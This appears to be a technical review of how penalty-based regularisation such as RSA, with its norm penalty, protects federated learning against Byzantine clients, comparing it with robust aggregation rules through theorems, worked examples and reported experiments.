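# Regularisation against Byzantine clients in federated learning, with and without a central server

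## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and what a penalty term does

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains on its own records and sends model parameters to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. Since the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check that a message came from honest training. A client that sends false messages, whether through malice or malfunction, is called a Byzantine client. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing, which concerns reaching agreement when some participants lie.

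One defence adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as a client's model moves away from the server's. The shape of the penalty limits how much any one client can influence the server's model. Researchers have studied such penalties since 2013 for networks in which clients communicate only with their neighbours, and since 2018 for systems with a server.

### A training round and its weak point

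McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) set out the standard procedure, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. Each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients, which improve their copies by gradient descent. Each client computes the gradient of its loss, a vector that contains the slope in every parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It takes a small step the opposite way, repeats this over its local data and returns the improved model. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the next round starts from that average. If each client takes only one local step, averaging the models gives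 the same result as averaging the gradients, so both kinds of message share the same weakness.

That weakness is the averaging step, because a single client can set the average to any value. Suppose five clients with equally large datasets train a model with a single parameter, and the four honest ones return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.2. If the fifth client wants the average to be −10, it returns −54.2, so that the five numbers add up to −50. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that if the server uses any linear combination of the messages with fixed non-zero weights, one attacker can make the result any vector it chooses.

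Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *RSA* that when the messages are gradients, an attacker can send minus the sum of all the others, so that the total is zero and the model stops updating. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) add in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that moderate-sized messages, which are hard to detect, can still do significant damage even when few machines send them.

### What attackers may do, and what training can still aim for

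In the standard threat model, the server is reliable but a Byzantine client may send it anything. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the attackers also know the server's rule and every honest message, and they can coordinate. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, let the set of attackers change between rounds, whereas Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, keep it fixed.

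The one limit on attackers is that they must make up less than half of the clients. Otherwise they could behave like a coherent honest majority, and the honest clients would look like the attackers. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that this limit applies to the clients taking part in each round. Fifty attackers among a thousand clients are a small minority, but they exceed the limit in any round of five clients that includes three of them.

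*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists Byzantine attacks alongside the related threats of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training examples, and backdoors, which make the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A Byzantine client can send anything, including an update computed from poisoned data. But the guarantees in this literature concern the overall loss, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

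Under these assumptions it makes little sense to minimise the loss of all clients, because the server can never get at a Byzantine client's true data. Li and colleagues therefore aim for what one may call the consensus optimum, the single model that minimises the honest clients' total loss:

x* = the x that minimises Σ f_i(x) + f_0(x), with the sum over honest clients i only.

Here f_i is the loss of client i, and f_0 is an optional term that keeps the model simple. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) still starts from essentially this goal, with an average in place of the sum. The server cannot apply the formula directly because it does not know which clients belong in the sum.

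### Robust aggregation and the honest outlier

Most defences keep the objective unchanged and replace the average with a rule that resists outliers, an approach known as robust aggregation. Yin and colleagues analysed two such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Chen and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors.

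Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one of the received vectors. With n clients and f attackers, the server scores each vector by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the vector with the lowest score. The server must count only near neighbours, because otherwise two attackers could cooperate. One would send a vector remote enough to drag the centre of the whole set away, and the other would send a vector at that centre, which the server would select. Krum also needs at least 2f + 3 clients, so, as Malkani (2026) points out in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, four hospitals cannot use it against even one attacker.

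On the five numbers above, both medians give 1.0, and so does the trimmed mean if the server drops one value at each end. Krum can give either 1.0 or 1.1, because their scores tie. All these rules work well here because the honest clients nearly agree.

Honest clients often hold different data. One hospital's scans reflect the patients of its region, and one person's phone reflects that person's habits. These differences are usually called heterogeneity and are commonly measured by ζ², an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues show the trouble this causes with a simple example in which an odd number of honest clients each hold +1 or −1, in almost equal numbers. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1.

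The same authors then trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 clients and no attackers, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. In a second experiment, 5 of 25 clients were attackers that copied one honest client. Krum's accuracy fell to 37.33%, while plain averaging still reached 92.73%. No filter can catch these attackers, because each of their messages is identical to one that an honest client sent.

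In Malkani's audit of real hospital data, median-type rules discounted whichever institution sent the most atypical updates. In a heart disease dataset this was the Swiss hospital, which held 6.2% of the training data, but in two other datasets the rules tended to discount larger institutions.

A cleverer rule cannot remove the problem entirely, because a server that receives a strange update cannot tell from the update alone whether it is an attack or comes from valuable, unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues used this argument to prove that, if a share δ of the clients are attackers, then for any algorithm there are cases in which the squared gradient of the honest loss at the final model is at least of order δζ², however long training runs. This limit does not apply when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, as very large models sometimes can.

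*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a single aggregation step by dividing the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the spread of the honest inputs. With n clients, f of them attackers, the worst-case ratio is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. For 20 clients and 4 attackers, this lower bound is one third, and the bounds given for Krum put its worst-case ratio between about 1.3 and 7.8.

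### Ridge terms, squared penalties and norm penalties

The limit that Karimireddy and colleagues proved holds for any algorithm, including one that uses a penalty. A penalty restricts an attacker's influence in a different way, but the word "regularisation" tends to obscure how, because it covers several unrelated techniques. The most familiar is the ridge term, a multiple of the squared size of the model, ‖x‖², which keeps parameters small so that the model does not overfit. It involves only one model and does not protect against attackers. In Li and colleagues' formula, it would go into f_0.

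A disagreement penalty compares at least two models, so each client i now keeps its own model x_i and the server keeps a model x_0. Training minimises the clients' losses plus a penalty weight λ times a measure of how far each x_i is from x_0.

The measure may be half the squared distance, ½‖x_i − x_0‖². Liu and Zhou (2024), in *Analysis of Regularized Federated Learning*, study a close variant that measures distance from the average of the clients' models. At λ = 0 every client trains alone, and as λ grows without limit all clients end up with one common model. Values in between let the models differ somewhat, which is useful when the data are heterogeneous. Liu and Zhou do not have attackers in mind. RSA, the method of Li and colleagues, instead uses a norm penalty, which is the unsquared distance ‖x_i − x_0‖.

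Whether the penalty uses half the squared distance or the plain distance decides whether it protects the server. In gradient descent, each client's penalty term pulls the server's model towards that client's message with a force equal to the term's slope. The slope of half the squared distance is the distance itself, so the pull grows without limit as the message gets further from the model. The slope of the plain distance is always 1, so the pull stays the same however far away the message is.

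| Distance between the server's model and a message | Pull under the squared penalty | Pull under the norm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1λ | λ |
| 1 | λ | λ |
| 54.2 | 54.2λ | λ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000λ | λ |

Suppose the server's model is at 0 in the example with five clients. Under the squared penalty, the honest messages pull it upwards with a total force of 4.2λ, but the attacker's message of −54.2 pulls it downwards with a force of 54.2λ, so the model moves the wrong way. Under the norm penalty, four clients pull it upwards with a force of λ each and the attacker pulls it downwards with λ, which leaves a net force of 3λ in the right direction. If the five messages stayed fixed, the model would settle at −10 under the squared penalty and at 1.0 under the norm penalty. These are the average and the median of the messages, because the average minimises the sum of squared distances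 and, in one dimension, the median minimises the sum of unsquared distances.

The Huber loss is a compromise between the two, squared up to a threshold and linear beyond it. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove that minimising it is equivalent to centred clipping, a rule in which the server shortens every long deviation to a maximum length before averaging. They also show that attackers who send distant updates still shift the result, even though their pull is capped, by an amount that grows with heterogeneity and with the attackers' share.

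The norm penalty also has a kink at zero, which the squared penalty lacks. In one dimension the norm is |x|, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, with no single slope at zero itself. Any number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient there, meaning the slope of a line that touches the curve at zero and never rises above it.

The kink is useful because it lets a norm penalty of finite weight bring honest models into exact agreement. For example, an honest client might have loss ½(x − 3)², which is smallest at x = 3, while the server's model is fixed at 0. With a squared penalty the client settles at 3/(1 + λ), which gets closer to 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. With a norm penalty it settles at 3 − λ when λ is below 3, and at exactly 0 when λ is 3 or more. However, λ is also the most force each attacker can exert on the server's model, so q attackers together can pull it with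 a force of up to qλ.

With many parameters, the meaning of "a force of at most λ" depends on the norm used in the penalty, because the pull is measured in that norm's dual. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the pull is a vector of length λ that points towards the client's model. For the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries, the dual is the largest absolute entry. The server then uses only the sign of the difference in each parameter, and the pull on each parameter is at most λ. Across d parameters, the pull can still have a Euclidean length of λ√d, which is large for a modern model.

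Whether capping the force also caps the damage depends on the loss. A function is strongly convex with constant μ if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola (μ/2)‖x‖². Such a function has exactly one minimum, and a constant force of size F can move the minimum by at most F/μ. A loss with a flat bottom has no such bound. Proofs often also assume smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance travelled. Adding a ridge term makes any convex loss strongly convex, but neural network losses are generally not convex. Karimireddy and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both criticise RSA on this ground, because its analysis requires strong convexity.

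### Networks without a server

All of this assumes a server that every client trusts. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for doing without one: a server can crash, it can become a bottleneck, and it sees every client's model and may be malicious. In a decentralised round, each client trains on its own data, exchanges models with its neighbours, and combines the models it receives with its own.

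Such a network is a graph whose nodes are the clients, with a link between any two that exchange messages directly. The graph is connected if a path of links leads from every node to every other. The second smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix, called the algebraic connectivity, measures how well connected it is. The Laplacian has each node's number of links on the diagonal, −1 wherever two nodes share a link, and 0 elsewhere. The algebraic connectivity is zero when the graph is disconnected and small when it is nearly disconnected. It is about 0.1 for ten nodes in a chain and 10 for ten nodes that are all linked to one another.

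A system with a server can be treated as a star-shaped network, with a trusted node at the centre and a link to each client. Without a server, the penalty has to apply to disagreement between linked clients. The direct counterpart of the norm penalty is the total variation penalty, λ times the sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all links. Each neighbour can then pull a node's model with a force of at most λ, just as each client could pull the server's. But if one of a node's three neighbours is an attacker, only the other two can counteract its pull, and the attacker can send a different model along each of its links.

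## RSA: a capped penalty between each client and the server, 2018 to 2019

Li and colleagues released RSA, short for Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation, in 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2019. Proofs for most robust aggregation rules of the time assumed that all clients' data follow the same distribution. RSA's convergence proof does not need this assumption and places no limit on the number of attackers. Both properties are less useful than they first seem because of the value the penalty weight λ must take.

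### From a constraint to a penalty

Li and colleagues start from the consensus optimum x* and treat the term f_0 in its definition as the server's own loss. They give the server and each honest client a separate model, and require all of them to agree:

minimise Σ f_i(x_i) + f_0(x_0), subject to x_i = x_0 for every honest client i.

The answer is still x*, and the server still cannot compute it. A hard constraint would also be dangerous if an attacker slipped in, since a client that refused to budge would force everyone else to adopt its model. Li and colleagues therefore turn the constraint into a price:

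minimise Σ [f_i(x_i) + λ‖x_i − x_0‖] + f_0(x_0).

A client's model may now differ from the server's, with a penalty of λ for each unit of distance. The method works with any ℓp norm where p ≥ 1, but most experiments use the ℓ1 norm.

Gradient descent on this objective gives one update rule for clients and one for the server. In each round the server sends x_0 to every client, and every client sends its own model to the server. An honest client then takes a step of size α:

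x_i ← x_i − α [g_i + λ sign(x_i − x_0)].

Here g_i is the gradient of the client's loss on a small random batch of its examples, and "sign" turns each entry of a vector into +1 or −1 (for an entry of exactly zero, any number in between will do). The server's step is

x_0 ← x_0 − α [∇f_0(x_0) + λ Σ sign(x_0 − x_i) + λ Σ sign(x_0 − z_j)],

where the first sum runs over the honest clients, the second runs over the attackers, and z_j is whatever attacker j sent. The server cannot tell the two sums apart and does not need to. It simply adds up the signs for all the messages it receives.

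The server uses only the signs from each message, so q attackers can add at most qλ to any entry of its direction, whatever values they send. They can influence honest clients only by shifting x_0, which pulls each honest client with a force of at most λ.

The RSA server counts signs, but when honest clients disagree it can still settle at their mean rather than their median, because the clients react to the server. Suppose three honest clients hold the number +1 and two hold −1, so that the mean is 0.2 and the median is 1. If λ is large enough, each client's model stays close to the server's and moves from one side of it to the other over the rounds. A client whose data pull it strongly upwards spends more rounds above the server than below, and its signs, multiplied by λ, average out to the force of that pull. With a loss of ½(x − 1)² or ½(x + 1)² for each client and a negligible f_0, the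 pulls balance at the mean, where the clients with −1 pull with a force of 1.2 each and the clients with +1 with a force of 0.8 each. This requires λ to be at least 1.2, because no client can pull the server with a force greater than λ.

### How large the penalty weight must be

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues turns this condition into a general rule. It assumes that f_0 and every honest client's loss are strongly convex and smooth. Define the consensus threshold as

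λ0 = the largest value of ‖∇f_i(x*)‖ among the honest clients i,

measured in the dual of the norm that the penalty uses. If λ is at least λ0, the penalised problem has exactly one solution, and in it every model equals x*. The penalty then costs nothing in accuracy as long as nobody attacks.

The proof checks that no model has a reason to move away from x*. When all models agree, each penalty term sits at its kink, where the subgradients are all the vectors whose dual norm is at most 1. Since client i's gradient at x* has a dual norm of at most λ, one of these vectors, ν_i, satisfies

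∇f_i(x*) + λν_i = 0.

Client i therefore satisfies its optimality condition. The server's condition is ∇f_0(x*) − λ Σ ν_i = 0. Substituting λν_i = −∇f_i(x*) gives ∇f_0(x*) + Σ ∇f_i(x*) = 0, which holds because x* minimises the total loss. The solution is unique because of strong convexity.

The threshold for λ depends heavily on the norm. For a gradient with 7,850 entries, each equal to 0.01, the ℓ1 norm requires a λ of only 0.01, because its dual is the largest absolute entry. The Euclidean norm requires about 0.89. The ℓ∞ norm, which measures distance by the largest difference, requires 78.5, because its dual is the sum of absolute entries.

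### Convergence and the error floor

Theorem 2 covers training under attack. It bounds D, the squared distance between the models of the server and all honest clients, taken together, and the solution of the penalised problem. If the steps eventually shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k counts the rounds, then after enough rounds

expected D ≤ Δ1/(k + 1) + ᾱΔ2, with Δ2 = λ²q²d/ε.

In this formula, d is the number of parameters, ᾱ sets the scale of the step size, and ε is a constant that must be small compared with the curvature of f_0. The first term shrinks to zero at the rate 1/k, the same as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent without attackers. The second term is the error floor, which grows with λ²q², so doubling the number of attackers can double the distance and quadruple the squared distance.

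To prove this, Li and colleagues work out how D changes in one round. Strong convexity draws the models towards the solution and shrinks D by a factor of 1 − ηα, where η depends on the curvature of the losses. The randomness of the batches and the length of the steps add at most α²Δ0, for some constant Δ0. The honest clients' penalty terms do no harm, because the penalty is convex and so on balance pulls the models towards the solution. That leaves the attackers' pull on the server, which may point the wrong way in every round. The proof splits its effect into two parts. One is ε times the server's squared distance from the solution, which the curvature of f_0 can absorb, and the other is Δ2. Together these give

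expected new D ≤ (1 − ηα) × old D + α²Δ0 + αΔ2.

As the steps get smaller, the term with α² shrinks faster than the others, so the random errors of honest clients average out. The attackers' effect remains, because their pull and the restoring force are both proportional to α and balance at D = Δ2/η however small the steps become.

Theorem 3 combines the two results. When λ is at least λ0, the penalised solution is the consensus optimum, so the bound of Theorem 2 also applies to the distance from x*. When λ is smaller, the penalised solution differs from x*, and the bound becomes 2Δ1/(k + 1) + 2ᾱΔ2 + 2Δ3, where Δ3 is the squared model bias. Raising λ therefore gives attackers more influence, but honest clients need a large enough λ to bring the server to the right model.

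### An example with four clients

An example with a single parameter illustrates the trade-off. The server's own term is ½x², three honest clients each have the loss ½(x − 4)², and a fourth client is an attacker. The consensus optimum solves x + 3(x − 4) = 0, so it is 3. Each honest client's gradient there is 3 − 4 = −1, so λ0 is 1.

The attacker does the most damage by always staying on the same side of the server. If it pulls downwards with λ = 0.5, the honest clients pull upwards with 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the attacker takes away 0.5. The server's own term pulls back with a force equal to x_0, so the server settles at 1, 2 below the optimum. For λ = 2, each honest client pulls with less than the maximum force, so its model stays equal to the server's. All four models then settle at 2.5, the solution of x + 3(x − 4) + 2 = 0. The table gives the server's final model for several penalty weights.

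| λ | No attack | Attacker pulls down | Attacker pulls up | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 1 |
| 4/3 | 3 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

When λ is at least 4/3, the worst error is λ/4, which is the attacker's force divided by the combined curvature of the server's term and the three honest losses. The bound in Theorem 2 scales correctly with λ² but is far from tight. In this example, its floor for the four models' total squared error is at least 4λ², whereas the true value is λ²/4.

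Li and colleagues recommend setting λ somewhat below λ0, accepting slightly less agreement for a lower error floor. That advice is wrong here, because the best weight is a third above λ0. At λ0, the honest clients need all their pull to hold the server at 3 against its own term, so they cannot also counter the attacker's. The advice works better when a single unusual client sets the threshold, as discussed below. The server cannot calculate λ0 in either case, because it depends on the honest clients' gradients at a model that is not yet known, so in practice λ has to be found by trial and error.

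### The experiments on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested RSA on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They trained softmax regression, a linear classifier, with 20 clients, of which 4 or 8 were attackers. In most tests they assigned the images to clients at random, so the clients had similar data. In the hardest test they gave all the images of each digit to two clients.

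| Attack | What each attacker sends | λ with 4 and with 8 attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value | 100 for every parameter | 0.07 and 0.07 | RSA and the geometric median stay close to attack-free training with 4 attackers and hardly change with 8; Krum and the coordinate-wise median do worse |
| Sign flipping | Its true message times −4 | 0.07 and 0.01 | Plain averaging fails; RSA and both medians perform similarly |
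| Gaussian noise | Random numbers with a standard deviation of 10,000 | 0.07 and 0.07 | Plain averaging fails; RSA and the geometric median beat Krum and the coordinate-wise median |
| Copying, with two clients per digit | The message of one honest client | 0.5 | With 4 attackers Krum fails and RSA leads; with 8, only RSA still works |

The copying attack gives the strongest evidence for RSA. When 8 of the 20 clients are attackers, the images of four digits are missing from training, so no method can get much more than 60% of the test images right. The attackers all copy one honest client, so nine of the 20 messages are identical, and a tenth comes from another client with the same digit. Krum and the medians then follow the messages for that digit, while RSA comes close to the 60% limit.

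The other tests are less demanding. Even plain averaging survives the same-value attack, because adding the same number to every parameter of a softmax classifier raises the scores of all ten digits equally and leaves its predictions unchanged. Yet Li and colleagues used this attack to study the effect of λ. They found that accuracy fell both when λ was very small, because clients then learned little from one another, and when it was large. They also changed λ from one test to another, which in practice would require knowing what kind of attack to expect.

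Li and colleagues compared three norms, both without an attack and under the same-value attack. They set the penalty weight λ to 0.1 without the attack and 0.07 under it for the ℓ1 norm, to 1.4 and 1.2 for the Euclidean norm, and to 51 and 20 for the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ1 and Euclidean norms gave similar accuracy, and the ℓ∞ norm did worse. The ℓ∞ norm needs a very large λ to bring the clients into agreement, so they chose a smaller one, which left the clients' models further apart than under the other norms. RSA took only slightly more computing time than plain averaging and less than Krum. The geometric median was the slowest method.

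The theorems do little to explain these results. The proofs require the clients' own losses to be strongly convex, but they were not, because only f_0 contained a ridge term, 0.005‖x‖². The bounds would be uninformative even if they applied. For the step sizes used in the experiments, which shrink as 1/√k, the paper's supplement proves that the penalised loss ends up at most Δ2/2 above its minimum. With about 7,850 parameters, 4 attackers and λ = 0.07, Δ2/2 exceeds 30,000, whereas an untrained model that gives every digit the same probability has a total loss of only about 37 over the 16 honest clients. The proofs show how the error can grow with λ and q, but not how accurate the classifier will be.

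RSA was still competitive with other methods of its generation in a recent comparison, although not always the best. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) reports tests of softmax regression on MNIST with 10 honest clients, who held uneven shares of each digit, and 2 attackers. The attackers used the Min-Max attack, sending messages as far from the honest average as they could without standing out from the spread of honest messages. RSA with the Euclidean norm reached 88.49% accuracy without the attack and 85.81% with it. The trimmed mean fell from 89.40% to 81.10%, the geometric median from 88.92% to 84.89%, and Krum from 80.37% to 65.93%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothes, the geometric median was about one percentage point ahead of RSA under attack.

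### Heterogeneity returns through the threshold

Li and colleagues present RSA as suitable for heterogeneous data because none of its assumptions limits how much clients may differ. But λ0 is the largest gradient of any honest client at the consensus optimum x*, which measures how strongly that client's data pull it away from the common model. If all honest clients had the same data, their gradients at x* would be equal, each just large enough to offset its share of the pull of f_0. As their data differ more, λ0 grows, and the force each attacker can exert grows by the same amount.

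In the four-client example, suppose the three honest losses are centred on 1, 4 and 7 instead of all on 4. The consensus optimum is still 3, but the gradients there are now 2, −1 and −4, so λ0 rises from 1 to 4. The smallest worst-case error over all λ also rises fourfold, from 1/3 to 4/3.

In this case too, the server can reasonably choose a λ well below the threshold λ0 without losing protection against the worst attack, because every λ from 7/3 to 16/3 gives the same worst-case error of 4/3. The drawback is model bias, which at λ = 7/3 is 5/9 even when no client attacks.

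The figure of 4/3 arises because, within that range of λ, an attacker that pulls downwards exactly cancels the upward pull of the client centred on 7. The server ends up at 5/3, where it would be with only its own term and the other two clients. One attacker can therefore in effect remove one honest client, and it will choose the client whose absence does the most damage.

Other methods face the same problem. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, proved that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε only if the clients' losses are sufficiently redundant. With n clients and up to f attackers, this means that removing up to f clients from any group of n − f must not move the minimum of the group's total loss by more than ε. They also showed that this condition is enough to guarantee an error of 2ε, but their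 algorithm has to compare too many subsets of clients to be practical.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, derived upper and lower bounds on the error of training with robust aggregation that match up to constant factors. If each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, the part of the error floor due to random batches disappears, but the part due to heterogeneity remains under any aggregation rule.

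*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) describes heterogeneity in a way that is easy to compare with λ0. It assumes that the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of that mean. At the optimum of the honest loss the mean gradient is zero, so G² must be at least the average squared gradient of the honest clients there. RSA's threshold λ0 depends on the largest of these gradients instead of the average. A single very unusual honest client may hardly affect G² when there are many clients, but it can determine λ0 on its own.

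RSA does avoid assuming a limit on heterogeneity that holds for every possible model. Many proofs assume such a limit, and Allouah and colleagues show that it fails even for least-squares regression with two clients. If one client has the loss ½x² and the other has a constant loss, their gradients are x and 0, and the gap between them grows without bound as x does. The threshold λ0 depends on the gradients at only one point, where they are always finite. Theorem 1 therefore covers losses that the older assumption excludes, but it does not establish in advance how large λ0 will be.

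### What happens without an honest majority

Theorem 2 sets no condition on the number of attackers. Dong says the error floor of a later penalty method also holds "without requiring an honest majority". These results seem to contradict the usual requirement that attackers make up less than half of the clients. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, call the problem of minimising the honest clients' loss unsolvable when that requirement is not met.

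Liu and colleagues give a short proof for deterministic algorithms. Suppose there are two clients, one of them an attacker, and an algorithm whose error never exceeds ε. The attacker behaves like an honest client whose loss is the other client's loss shifted sideways by slightly more than 2ε. The server cannot tell which client is honest, so it must return the same answer whichever one is. That answer would have to lie within ε of both minima, which is impossible because they are more than 2ε apart. The argument extends to any number of clients of which at least half are attackers.

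This argument also applies to RSA. Suppose the server's term is ½x², the honest client's loss is ½(x − a)², and the attacker imitates a client with the loss ½(x + a)². The two clients' pulls cancel, so the server stays at 0 for any λ. The consensus optimum is a/2, so the error is also a/2, which can be arbitrarily large. Theorem 3 still holds because λ0 is also a/2 and the error floor grows with it. Liu and colleagues require a fixed ε that holds for all losses, whereas the bound of Li and colleagues depends on the losses and so can remain true when it no longer offers any protection.

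The original four-client example shows how protection runs out as attackers join the three honest clients.

| Attackers | Best λ | Smallest worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | any up to 4 | 3 |

Three attackers cancel the honest clients' pull on the server, one for one. The server's model then drifts to 0, the minimum of the server's own term, which is where it would end up if the server ignored all its clients.

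In general, once q is at least r and λ is at least λ0, the guarantee is no better than what the server could achieve without any clients. Since x* minimises the total loss, the honest gradients at x* add up to −∇f_0(x*). With r honest clients, ∇f_0(x*) therefore has a dual norm of at most rλ0. If the server ignored every message and minimised f_0 alone, its distance from x* would be at most √d·rλ0/μ0, where μ0 is the strong convexity constant of f_0. The error floor in Theorem 3 corresponds to a distance of at least √d·qλ/μ0. A smaller λ does not help, because the model bias it adds is at least as large as the gain. f_0 is usually a ridge term, so the model the server would reach without clients has every parameter at zero.

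Even an honest majority may not be enough when data are heterogeneous. Allouah and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed accuracy if the share of attackers reaches 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half only when B is zero, and it falls to one third when B² is 1 and one quarter when B² is 2.

RSA has the practical advantage that its server does not use an estimate of the number of attackers, which Krum and the trimmed mean both need. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) proved in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that underestimating this number can make the error arbitrarily large, while overestimating it makes the method less accurate than it could be. With n clients, f attackers and an estimate of e attackers, the best achievable error is proportional to e/(n − f − e). For 20 clients and 4 attackers, this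 ratio is one third if the estimate is correct and 1 if the estimate is 8.

With RSA, each additional attacker adds at most λ to the total force, so a few more attackers than expected do not cause a sudden collapse. The choice of λ still depends on the number of attackers, but it is not obvious whether more attackers call for a larger or smaller λ. In the four-client example, the best λ rises from 4/3 to 2 when a second attacker joins, whereas Li and colleagues lowered λ from 0.07 to 0.01 when they doubled the number of sign-flipping attackers.

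## Faster and compressed penalty methods with a server, 2020 to 2026

RSA needs many rounds, and every client uploads a full model in each one. Later methods keep its objective, with one model per client and a limit on each client's influence on the server, but aim to use fewer rounds or shorter messages. Either change makes the server keep information between rounds, which attackers can exploit.

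### A smooth penalty and accelerated steps

Dong, Giannakis and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning Over Heterogeneous Datasets*, introduced a faster method, FRPG (fault-resilient proximal gradient). It uses Nesterov's acceleration, which combines the latest gradient with a running record of earlier ones and usually needs far fewer steps on smooth functions. RSA's norm penalty has a kink, so FRPG replaces it with the Huber penalty

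p(y) = ‖y‖²/(2μ) if ‖y‖ ≤ μ, and ‖y‖ − μ/2 otherwise,

where y is the difference between the server's model and a client's, and μ is now a small distance that sets how far the rounding of the kink extends. The slope of p has length ‖y‖/μ within that distance and 1 beyond it. After multiplication by λ, a client still pulls with a force of at most λ.

Without the kink, honest models no longer agree exactly. In the earlier example of a client with loss ½(x − 3)² and a server fixed at 0, a Huber penalty with λ = 4 and μ = 0.1 leaves the client at 3/41, or about 0.07, instead of 0. In general, if the gradient of a client's own loss at the solution has norm less than λ, the client's model is within μ of the server's.

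In each round the FRPG server computes

u_0 = (1 − β)x_0 + βv_0,

x_0 ← u_0 − ∇f_0(u_0)/α,

v_0 ← v_0 − [δ0(v_0 − u_0) + ∇f_0(u_0) + Σ g_i]/(δ0 + αβ).

The vector v_0 stores a record of earlier gradients, and δ0 is the strong convexity constant of the server's own term f_0. In round k, β equals 2/(k + 2) and α grows in proportion to k², so the steps get shorter. The sum runs over all clients, including attackers, and g_i = λ∇p(x_0 − x_i) is the gradient of the penalty for client i. Honest clients keep the same three kinds of vector. They choose each new model by balancing a linear approximation of their loss against the penalty for differing from the server's newest model. This is faster than using the penalty's gradient from the previous round.

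Dong and colleagues note that acceleration makes plain averaging diverge under attack. Xu, Fan and colleagues point out in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) that momentum can accumulate the errors of inexact gradients, including the gradients that robust aggregation rules return. In FRPG, the damage stays limited as long as each attacker adds a vector of length at most λ to the sum.

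The gap between the penalised loss and its minimum then shrinks at the rate 1/K over K rounds, apart from an error floor. Dong and colleagues compare this with a rate of log K/√K for RSA, but that rate applies when RSA's step sizes shrink as 1/√k. When they shrink as 1/k, the squared distance between RSA's models and the solution falls at the rate 1/k, the same rate that FRPG's bound implies. The evidence that FRPG is faster therefore comes mostly from experiments.

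A variant, LFRPG, reduces communication further. Each client takes several local steps while the server's model stays fixed, then uploads the average of its pulls over those steps.

The 2020 experiments used softmax regression with 16 honest clients, 4 attackers and λ = 1.6. On USPS, a small dataset of handwritten digits, the attackers relabelled every digit y as 9 − y. FRPG reached about 71% accuracy after roughly 1,200 rounds, and LFRPG reached it after 400 rounds of ten local steps each. Plain averaging took 4,000 rounds, and RSA and the geometric median took longer. This attack was a weak test of robustness, since plain averaging beat two robust methods. Under a Gaussian noise attack, plain averaging failed, and on Fashion-MNIST both FRPG and LFRPG finished 9.89 percentage points above RSA and 4.13 above the geometric median.

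The competing methods all used the same step sizes, so some of that lead may come from tuning. When Dong repeated the comparison in 2026 and tried six settings for each method, RSA was two percentage points ahead of FRPG on MNIST without an attack.

FRPG also has a security gap that RSA does not. In RSA, each client sends its model and the server computes the pull, so the cap on the pull holds whatever the client sends. In FRPG, each client computes its own pull and sends the result. The proof assumes that attackers' vectors also have length at most λ, but the server does not check their length.

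### Signs as a safe form of compression

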